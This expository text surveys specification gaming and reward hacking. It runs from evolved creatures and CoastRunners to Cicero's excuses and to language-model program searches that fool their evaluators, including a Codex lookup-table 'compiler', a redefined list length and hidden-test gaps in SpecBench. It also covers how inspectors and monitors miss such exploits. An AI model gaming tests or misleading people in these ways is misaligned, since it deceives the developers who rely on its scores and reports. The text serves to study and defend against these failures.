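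Another approach trains several world models and penalizes plans on which their predictions disagree. *World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's longer paper, describes disagreement as a sign that the models are working beyond their training data. According to the survey, caution is especially important when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, because it can't collect new data to correct a mistake.

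On Wall, a penalty for disagreement among five predictors raised CEM's success from 39% to 61%, while the round-trip check reached 76%. The predictors may have agreed on some wrong answers because they learned from the same faulty positions. A penalty on unfamiliar plans also discourages exploration, including exploration that would improve the model.

### Shorter plans and frequent replanning

The safe-horizon formula favors predicting fewer steps, but these may not reach far enough to be useful. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors, and found that planning still failed when the target lay beyond the last predicted step. A developer who shortens the plan therefore needs an intermediate target or a reliable estimate of what happens after the plan ends.

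In *model predictive control*, the system plans many steps, carries out only the first one or few, observes the result and plans again. This corrects some errors before they grow. With replanning, CEM's success rose from 64% to 70% on Cube and from 77% to 85% on TwoRoom. On Wall it rose from 39% to 88%, but the setup there also stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans got much worse. Adding the round-trip check to replanning raised success on Cube to 81% and made almost no difference on Wall.

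Replanning can also make exploitation worse. Planners often save time by starting each search from the previous solution, and Boney and colleagues note that this amounts to more rounds of optimization for each action. Replanning also can't undo an action that has already caused damage, such as a valve setting that pushes a reactor past its pressure limit.

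## Strategies that designers did not foresee

An *unforeseen strategy* is a way of getting a high score that the task's designers did not expect. Some serve the true objective, while others raise the proxy score but defeat the objective.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places unforeseen strategies on a spectrum, from AlphaGo's move 37, which helped the program win a game of Go, to a robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it. The arm's designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and flipping the block raised that face. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of strategy apart.

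One test is to explain to the designers how a strategy gets its score and ask whether they still count it as a success. They would reject the flipped block, because they wanted a stack, but accept a winning Go move, however odd, because they wanted the program to win under the rules. The answer is less clear when designers have expectations they never wrote down.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

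In 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a *shoulder hit* on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the center. Go players learn early to play it only on the third or fourth line, because a higher one usually gives the opponent too much territory below it.

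Even AlphaGo's developers could not tell at first whether the move was good. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Marc Lanctot, who worked on the program and watched from DeepMind's London office. The colleague explaining the game to the room was taken aback and paused. The group then spent an hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. According to David Silver, who was with the team in Seoul, the stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game.

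Silver says that players now regard move 37 as reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Lanctot cites a 2023 study as showing that creative moves by superhuman programs have improved human play. That improvement reflects many moves by several programs, so it can't be attributed to move 37 alone.

AlphaGo used tree search during the game, guided by networks trained partly through self-play. Silver credits discoveries like move 37 to self-play, in which the system tries variations, keeps those that work and builds on them millions of times. He does not separate the contribution of training to move 37 from that of search.

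Go suits this kind of discovery because the rules determine who has won. A strategy that keeps winning against strong opponents serves the true objective, whatever experts think of it. A single surprising move may still be a blunder, since the program chooses it using estimates that can be wrong, as KataGo's were against ring attacks.

### Bets far larger than the pot

The poker program Libratus changed how experts thought about bet sizes. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, explains that people usually size a bet relative to the pot, the money already at stake. With $100 in the pot, a player might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling bold. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Top players had long ignored such *overbets* because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason.

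A simplified calculation shows why overbets can work. Suppose the pot holds P dollars and a player bets B dollars, always with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. An opponent who calls risks B to win P + B. If a fraction q of these bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when

q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, so q = B/(P + 2B).

For a $100 bet into a $100 pot, q, the share of bets that are bluffs, is one-third. For a $10,000 bet, it is almost one-half. At these rates, each bet earns the player $100 on average, whether the opponent calls or folds. A larger bet therefore lets the player bluff more often without giving the opponent a profitable reply. If the player has an unbeatable hand 10% of the time, they can profitably make the smaller bet with 15% of hands and the larger one with almost 20%.

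The calculation also shows why overbets had a bad reputation. A player who bluffs too often, or whose strong hands are sometimes beaten, can lose $10,000 while trying to win $100. Brown says that overbets work only in the right situations and with the right balance of hands.

Libratus played top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017, two years after an earlier program had lost. The professionals lost by a wide margin, even though the team gave them a log at the end of each day of every hand the program had held. Players normally see an opponent's cards in only about a third of hands. Brown recalls opponents with the second-best possible hand spending five minutes deciding whether to call. Like AlphaGo, Libratus searched during play, recalculating its strategy for the rest of a hand as the betting went on.

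Brown says overbetting was one of the main techniques the experts planned to use more after the match, and that it has become much more popular in high-stakes games. He also says that professionals now train with poker programs. Brown is describing the influence of a program he made, but the result of the match doesn't depend on these claims.

### Creatures that ran on simulator errors

In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims used evolutionary search to design simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Both their bodies and the networks that controlled their joints could change from one generation to the next. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Sims scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, they became tall and rigid, and fell over. When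 a 10-meter tower topples, its center moves about 5 meters sideways, which over ten seconds is an average speed of half a meter per second. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

The falling creatures obeyed the simulated laws of physics, but some of the swimming creatures exploited errors in them. The simulator calculated motion in small time steps using the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. This is accurate enough for slow movement but can add energy to fast movement. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the energy by

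1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by about 10% over 1,000 steps. A weight that bounces ten times as fast gains energy by a factor of about 21,000.

Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly and used the extra energy to swim at unrealistic speeds. Evolution could find this trick without representing the error. A creature that happened to twitch a little faster swam a little farther, so it had more offspring, and some of them twitched faster still. Other creatures jumped by knocking the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air.

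Later work by Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the steps so long that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, and by repeating this the robots vibrated across the ground. The researchers responded by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size and adjusting the time step.

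### An oscillator that picked up radio waves

A search run on real hardware has no simulator errors to exploit, but it can still exploit gaps in how the designers measure success. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used evolution to configure a circuit board as an oscillator, a device that produces a regular electrical wave. They left out capacitors, which normally set the timing, to see whether evolution would find another way. The score rewarded a circuit for producing any signal, matching a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second and keeping that frequency steady.

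One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output frequency fluctuated rapidly. Dharna and colleagues explain that the circuit was a radio receiver. Metal tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The signal looked steady enough to score well because the evaluator measured it for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. The scoring also favored amplifiers, even those that amplified only noise, because it rewarded any output at all.

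Adrian Thompson's earlier experiment with a reconfigurable chip had a more ambiguous result. After 5,000 generations, his circuit perfectly distinguished a high-frequency signal from a lower one, as he wanted. But it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that particular chip. When he disabled parts that seemed disconnected, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those parts affected the rest electromagnetically. Lehman and colleagues count this circuit among the valid surprises, but an engineer who wanted to manufacture it would probably disagree, because it would need to work on other chips and at other temperatures.

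### The boat that did not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example from reinforcement learning, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers used those points as the training reward because they assumed a high score would mean a well-run race.

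The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average. A lap of the course offers a limited number of points, but the agent can keep scoring by circling for as long as the game lasts. The comparison is a little unfair to the human players, since someone who wants to win the race won't stay in a lagoon to collect points.

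Anyone who saw only the boat's score would have thought it was racing at a superhuman level. OpenAI suggests having the system learn from human demonstrations, because most people would try to finish the course. It also suggests adding human feedback, and a small amount might have been enough to stop the circling. Neither remedy is certain to work. A reward learned from people can also be wrong, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

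### Within the rules, against expectations

Some strategies achieve the stated goal in a way the designers would not have accepted beforehand. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinite board. One student's program used an evolved network and often won by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

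This strategy achieved the true objective if that was to win the tournament, but not if it was to play tic-tac-toe well, because the program won without ever getting five in a row. The students had probably never needed to distinguish between these objectives, since every ordinary way of winning satisfied both.

A controller for a fusion reactor had more serious side effects. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place. The first successful agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists. But it relied partly on coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the agent had found a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again. The team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it, and it then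 succeeded without the strain.

The strategy satisfied the reward function, but the true objective also included keeping the reactor intact. Engineers who designed controllers by hand already knew to avoid those coils, so nobody had needed to write this down as a rule. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in optical design, where evolution produced a lens system twice as good as earlier solutions, but one of its lenses was over 20 meters thick.

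Honesty is another expectation that is hard to specify. Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Its developers tried to keep its messages consistent with its plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, says that when Cicero planned to betray an ally, it generated several messages that were honest about the plan. A filter rejected them all because sending them would have been a strategic mistake, so Cicero sent nothing. Afterward it would often apologize and claim not to have seen the ally's message in time, and the ally would often forgive it.

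The rules of Diplomacy permit lying, so Cicero did not cheat. Whether its silence was a failure depends on why the developers wanted honest messages. Zijlstra says the reason was strategic, because players who lie often lose the trust of others. Silence followed by a plausible excuse preserved that trust, at least the first time. But if the developers wanted Cicero never to mislead anyone, the strategy defeated their purpose.

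The two collections of anecdotes sometimes disagree about whether a strategy is a valid solution or an exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot for which researchers wanted many different gaits, including one in which no foot ever touched the ground. The researchers thought this gait was impossible, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground, after researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when it fell. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk as a valid solution, while Dharna and colleagues call both gaits exploits. The six-legged robot project aimed to help robots with broken legs, and walking on elbows could do that. The humanoid's researchers had also asked for a variety of gaits, so it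 is debatable whether sliding defeated their objective.

### Why one fix may not be enough

Suppose one exploit earns 100 points, another earns 80, and the intended behavior earns 60. If the designers block the first exploit, a strong search will find the second. The designers may not know about the second until they have blocked the first, because every successful run used the first. The search will settle on the intended behavior only after they have blocked every higher-scoring exploit it can reach.

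Agents trained to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to keep enemies alive because this earned more reward. Each soldier was a separate agent, and the team earned reward for reducing an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies have shields that regenerate. If such an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it quickly earns the team reward for 100 points of damage. Letting the shields recover and removing them again adds another 50 each time.

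In the other exploit, the agents ran out of the area where the training program controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player took over. It was fairly good at fighting, so the reward went up even though the agents had learned only to leave. The researchers noticed this when they watched the battles, and they changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer intervene.

Dharna and colleagues present this as happening after the researchers had fixed the shield problem. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the second story, places it in the first experiments, which had no extra reward for damage, so the order is uncertain. Either way, correcting the reward might not have been enough. Rewarding only victories would have removed the incentive to farm shields, but it would still have rewarded agents for handing control to a better player.

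OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment produced a longer sequence of unforeseen strategies. Two teams of agents trained against each other in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden, and seekers earned reward for finding them. At first the playground had no boundaries, so the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the space and penalized agents for leaving it.

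The hiders then learned to block the entrances to a room with boxes and lock the boxes in place. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The researchers had hoped for strategies like these. Later, even with the ramps locked, the seekers brought a box to a ramp, jumped on top of the box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a box can't push it this way, but the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders found another error, which let them force a ramp through the wall and out of the playground by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

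Blocking a doorway and pushing a ramp through a wall both kept the hiders hidden, so the hiders got the same reward for either. Competition also kept the search going after one team had found a good strategy, because each success by the hiders gave the seekers a new problem to solve. The seekers might solve it by using a ramp cleverly or by exploiting an error in the simulator.

Fixes can work, though sometimes only after several attempts. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test's fixed inputs and stop copying when they appeared. Ofria then varied the inputs, and the programs evolved to use their speed-increasing behavior only some of the time. A program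 that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from it afterward. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed across generations in the main population and deleting any program that was faster than its ancestors.

Sims's creatures also evolved realistic ways of moving once he fixed the errors. In another project, physicists asked for an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search's result violated another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

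### How often this happens

These cases come from three kinds of optimization. AlphaGo and Libratus searched during play, and Cicero generated and filtered messages during play. Evolution produced Sims's creatures, the circuits, the tic-tac-toe network and Ofria's programs. The boat, the StarCraft teams, the hide-and-seek agents and the reactor controller found their strategies during training by reinforcement learning.

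The systems behind the two clearest successes, in Go and poker, searched during play, but this does not mean that such searches are safer. Both games have exact rules and a final result that nearly matches what the designers wanted, unlike the score in CoastRunners. Evolution can also produce valid strategies that nobody expected. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated organisms that followed a trail of food but could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many and incur a small penalty, but one run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end.

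The collections are little help in estimating how common either kind of strategy is, because neither counts the runs in which nothing unusual happened. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes, which they call "greatest hits," from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues present 26, including cases of language models that fooled automated judges, and their public request asked specifically for stories in which AI had surprised its creators.

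Published papers undercount exploits because researchers usually fix an exploit, run the experiment again and report only the final version. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between the intended and actual goals is probably the most common way evolutionary search surprises people. This is an informed opinion from experienced researchers, who leave a survey of how often surprises occur to future work.

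There is even less evidence on search strength. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so specifying the task correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve. One example that fits comes from NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The evaluator recorded a success 40% of the time, far more than they had expected, but the agent was staying on the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so monsters changed their appearance at every step. The evaluator recorded a success when a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle.

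Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored the game more thoroughly, using an additional reward based on a language model's assessment of progress. But that reward also changed what the agent was optimizing for, so stronger search may not explain the discovery. Weak searches can find exploits too, as Sims's did when it evolved virtual creatures on the computers of 1994.

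In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared only after several earlier strategies, so a shorter training run might have missed it. This is another hint that stronger search finds more unforeseen strategies, but the opponents also changed throughout, so more training was not the only difference. To measure the effect of search strength, researchers would need to run the same search at several strengths against the same flawed evaluator, then inspect the winner of every run, including the ones that looked ordinary.

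## Language models that search over programs

Karl Sims's evolutionary search altered its creatures at random, but a random change to a written program usually breaks it. A language model can read a program, propose a sensible change and write code that still runs. This makes evolutionary search practical for much longer programs, though the scores still come from an evaluator that may be wrong.

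### The AlphaEvolve loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with evolutionary search. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs each candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the higher-scoring programs found so far.
2. A language model reads them and writes changed versions.
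3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The new programs join the population, and the best of them become parents in the next round.

Its predecessor, FunSearch, changed 10 to 20 lines of a single function. AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Each program AlphaEvolve wrote was usually a small search, rather than a program that outputs an answer directly. The search had a fixed time (such as 100 seconds) to improve on the best answer so far, and was scored on the best answer it found. Calling a language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a search that tries millions of answers with little compute. A run with 1,000 programs may therefore score billions of answers, which gives it far more chances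 to find an error in the evaluator than the number of programs suggests.

### How one inflated score spreads

The descendants of one overrated program can take over an evolutionary search within a few rounds.

Suppose a language model writes 20 new programs each round, each based on a parent drawn at random from the ten highest-scoring programs. One program exploits an error in the evaluator and gets a score that no correct program can match, and 80% of its offspring inherit the exploit. As one of ten parents, it produces two of the next 20 programs on average, and 1.6 of these also have the exploit. The number of programs with the exploit grows about 2.6-fold each round, from 1 to 2.6, 6.8 and 17.6. After about three rounds, all ten parents have it, and the search no longer selects programs for how well they solve the real problem.

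Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that this makes the rest of a search effectively meaningless. Many systems, including AlphaEvolve, keep separate populations, called *islands*, so that one early success doesn't take over all of them. But they also occasionally copy top-scoring programs between islands, which can spread an exploit too.

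### Mathematical results

AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. One of these was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Its evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres. Computer arithmetic is slightly inexact, so this total is rarely exactly zero, but if it is below about 10^−20, a nearby arrangement provably has no overlap.

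Longer searches could also find much better answers. In another problem, the goal is to make a certain ratio, which cannot exceed 1, as large as possible. The previous record was 0.889, and a quick run of AlphaEvolve reached 0.896. Two other mathematicians then reached 0.902 with a different method. When Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve run for several more hours, it adopted a similar method and reached 0.961.

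Some results depended on human help. On a problem about sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. On another problem, telling it that a better construction was possible led it to find one. Georgiev and colleagues think the system is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to try, and is probably unsuitable for problems that need a deep new insight.

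### What the evaluators failed to check

AlphaEvolve also exploited the evaluator in the first problem the team attempted. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area. The evaluator estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function for which these estimates were inaccurate.

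For example, an evaluator might estimate the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A curve with a very thin spike of height 1 at each of those points, and zero in between, has almost no area, but the evaluator would give it the same area as a solid block of height 1.

The exploit was easy to recognize because its scores were above 0.411, and mathematicians had already proved that the true ratio cannot exceed that value. Without a known limit, the same function might have looked like a discovery. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with equal steps. The overlap between such a function and its shifted copy is a series of straight-line segments when plotted against the shift, so an evaluator can find the exact minimum by checking a limited number of shifts.

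Other loopholes arose because some evaluators checked a condition only at selected points, even though it had to hold everywhere, and others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator, but its programs create the objects that the evaluator measures. One mathematician reported that a program had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. Python's usual command for measuring a list runs a function that belongs to the list, so a program can return a list of ten entries whose length comes back as 1,000. The evaluator had not checked that it was measuring an ordinary list.

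The programs could be over 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians mostly judged progress from charts of the scores, the objects the programs had constructed, and pictures of those objects. One said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating." The mathematicians would then change the evaluator and start again. Bäuerle and colleagues describe such exploits as frequent but do not count them.

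Noise in an evaluator can also mislead a search. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small networks that read a language model's internal activity and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe's score depended partly on the random values it started training with. The search chose from about 2,500 designs, so it partly selected lucky training runs, as any search does when it keeps the highest of many noisy scores. The researchers saw that performance on separate test data had improved less than the score, and they reduced the noise by training each design several times during evaluation. The search still found a real improvement. The final design had a weighted error of 2.5% on the test data, compared with 3.5% for the starting design.

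In a related search for difficult test inputs, some candidates were so long that they crashed the server. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so these candidates scored well. Counting a missing response as a failure reduced the problem.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for ways to save memory when a language model reads a long text. The model stores data about every word or word fragment it has read, and each candidate program had to choose which data to keep. One change to a program deleted the code that cut its selection down to the permitted size. The program then kept everything, so the language model lost no information and the program got an artificially high score.

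The evaluator had not checked how much data the program kept. It now rejects any output that breaks the size rule before measuring its quality. Such a small deletion could easily be accidental, but the selection process would still have favored it.

The evolutionary search contributed little to the final result in this study. Poudel and colleagues got most of the improvement by redesigning what the search could change and where it started. After the last redesign, the starting program scored about 91.2 on the main benchmark, and the search added only about 0.2.

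### SpecBench

These cases show that program search can exploit an evaluator, but not how often it does so or whether a longer search makes the problem worse. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both with *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 for the core of an operating system.

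Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which checks features one at a time, and can run it as often as it likes. The second set is hidden and combines features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can select, join and group rows, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The reference solution passes both sets. The main measure is

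gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The researchers tested three coding agents in about 2,000 runs. Codex and Claude Code used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenCode used several models from other developers. Each agent worked inside one of three search strategies:

- *AIDE* is a tree search that usually continues from the program with the highest visible score but can also start new branches.
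- *Linear* revises a single program repeatedly and returns the last version.
- *Autoresearch* also revises a single program but returns the version with the highest visible score.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their hidden scores varied greatly. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points for every strategy. With Codex, AIDE gave the highest hidden score and Autoresearch the largest gap. AIDE gave the largest gap with OpenCode. No strategy was consistently best, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy mattered less than the model's ability. Models that did better on the MMLU exam questions had smaller gaps because they passed more hidden tests.

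The gap grew with task size, by 28 points for every tenfold increase in program size according to the paper's abstract. The body of the paper gives 27 points, and only for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The worst gap was 21 points in the smallest tasks, which had reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points in tasks with reference solutions over 25,000 lines.

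However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The tasks also differed in programming language. Most of the small ones required Python, while the largest all required C or Go, in which some mistakes are harder to avoid.

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, the company that makes AIDE, so they have an interest in how the strategies compare. Their results don't particularly favor AIDE, though. It did best with one agent and worst with another, and the most blatant exploit they describe came from an AIDE run.

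In that run, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code written in C into instructions for a computer. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The resulting "compiler" looked up its input in the table and returned the stored output. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. AIDE discarded it in favor of the table, which had a much higher visible score. The following table compares these two programs with two others from the paper:

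| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler, built with human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The lookup table is a clear case of overoptimization.

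### Gaming or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues interpret any gap above zero as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. They argue that the hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. That is correct for a finished program, but an unfinished one can have a large gap even if the agent didn't game the tests.

Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of situations, and features fail independently. The program will pass 95% of tests that use one feature, 81% (0.95^4) of tests that use four, and 60% of tests that use ten. Its pass rate is then 14 points lower on four-feature tests than on one-feature tests, and 35 points lower on ten-feature tests, even if the agent never saw the visible tests.

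The researchers inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits, which supports this explanation. Far more often, features worked alone but not together, or the program mishandled unusual inputs. The database in the table had separate code for joining and grouping rows, and the grouping code could not find columns that a join had created. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate. The visible tests were still misleading, since a program that scored 100% on them failed most realistic queries. But an unfinished program like this one can be improved, whereas the lookup table had to be thrown away.

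Claude's C Compiler is a more striking example, because its makers never optimized it against SpecBench. They had tested it on a standard collection of valid C programs. It failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests, and at least 40 of those failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues call this real defect reward hacking, but they use the term too broadly.

The compiler's gap also depends heavily on the mix of tests. About half of the hidden tests came from the standard collection, which the compiler already passed in full. It passed about 66% of the other 149, so the gap would have more than doubled if the hidden set had left out the standard collection.

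A gap of zero does not guarantee that a program works either. Some compilers in the experiments had no gap because they failed both sets of tests completely.

This distinction matters when judging whether stronger models are safer. Ishibashi and colleagues looked specifically for exploits and found that more capable models produced them at higher rates, apparently the opposite of the SpecBench result. Both findings could be right, because a stronger model may leave less work unfinished, which reduces the average gap, and also be better at spotting weaknesses in the evaluator. But Ishibashi and colleagues tested only a few OpenAI models on a single problem, packing 26 circles into a square, so the pattern may not be general.

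### Whether more search widens the gap

In SpecBench, more search steps did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap grew late in the search with AIDE and Linear, but stayed fairly flat with Autoresearch. The largest gaps persisted throughout the search and often grew.

The gap can grow even as the programs improve. If a program goes from passing 60% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden ones to passing 98% and 75%, its gap grows from 10 to 23 points, but the program is much better. Zhao and colleagues plot the gap over time, but they would also need to plot the hidden score to show how often longer searches reduced true value. The lookup table shows that this can happen, but it comes from one run, chosen because it was extreme.

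An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, has similar limits. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The proxy was the speed of the program on its own, and the true objective was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. The researchers counted a case as reward hacking if the program got faster but training did not, which happened in about 74% of cases. The gap between the share of tasks with a proxy improvement and the share with a real improvement grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

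This is better evidence that longer searches make the proxy more misleading, because the difference more than doubled. But many of these cases may be harmless. If a small program takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, which ordinary variation in the measurements could hide. The developer would have wasted most of the search but would not have ended up with anything worse.

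### Exact checks

A developer can use a fast, approximate evaluator during the search and a stricter one on the best results. Georgiev and colleagues did this for Kakeya sets, collections of points that contain a line in every direction. They wanted the smallest possible set for each of infinitely many prime numbers, but the evaluator could test sets for only some of those primes.

AlphaEvolve found a promising construction in three dimensions. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a formula for its size and a proof that the construction works, including for the primes that the evaluator had never tested. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence in the proof. AlphaProof, a third system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

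Few results can go through this whole process. The proof in four dimensions involved more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof could not handle, so the researchers had to check it by hand. Most software has no complete mathematical specification to prove anything against.

### Tests outside the search

Hidden tests can expose exploits without anyone reading the program, as they did with the lookup table. Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend starting AlphaEvolve with a small run, comparing the optimized score with measurements the search did not use, fixing whatever explains the difference, and only then starting a larger run.

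A held-out test loses its value once the search uses it to choose programs. In the memory study, Poudel and colleagues describe the second stage of their evaluator as held out, but its result made up 75% of the score that guided the evolution. An error in either stage could therefore affect which programs survived.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the agents more of the difficult tests. On one database task, adding tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but the task had only 11 hidden tests, so that is a difference of about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. More thorough tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but the earlier tests didn't require it.

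### A second agent as inspector

Ishibashi and colleagues built a search system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads each program after it receives a score. If this agent decides that the program exploits the evaluator, the program can't become a parent.

AlphaEvolve's interface applies a similar idea before the search begins. A critique agent reads the planned experiment and warns the user about weaknesses that have led to exploits. The mathematicians in the user study found this helpful, but exploits remained common. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the evidence for their tools as limited.

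Asking an agent to inspect its own search is less dependable. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, the model sometimes reviewed the history of its changes and looked for signs of reward hacking. These are the shares of cases that the researchers counted as reward hacking:

| When the model reviewed its search | Graphics programs | Scheduling, packing and similar problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
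| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with graphics programs, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. Much of that difference may be chance, since there is no obvious reason for it. Reviewing each new best score gave the best result on one set of problems and the worst on the other.

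Independent inspectors also miss exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 517 recorded attempts in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the reward hacking. If a long search produces ten different exploits and an inspector has a 63% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is about 99%. The search will then favor a missed exploit, so the inspector in effect becomes part of the evaluator.

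Dharna and colleagues collected two further cases in which language models acted as judges. ACES searches for varied programming puzzles, and Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe answers. In both, the search found inputs that the judge rated incorrectly. A judge that only reads text cannot independently confirm what the text appears to show. For example, it might rate an answer as dangerous because of its tone, even though the answer contains nothing anyone could use. A developer can reduce this risk by having the judge run each program on new inputs as well as read its code, and by having people examine a sample of the winners that the judge approved.

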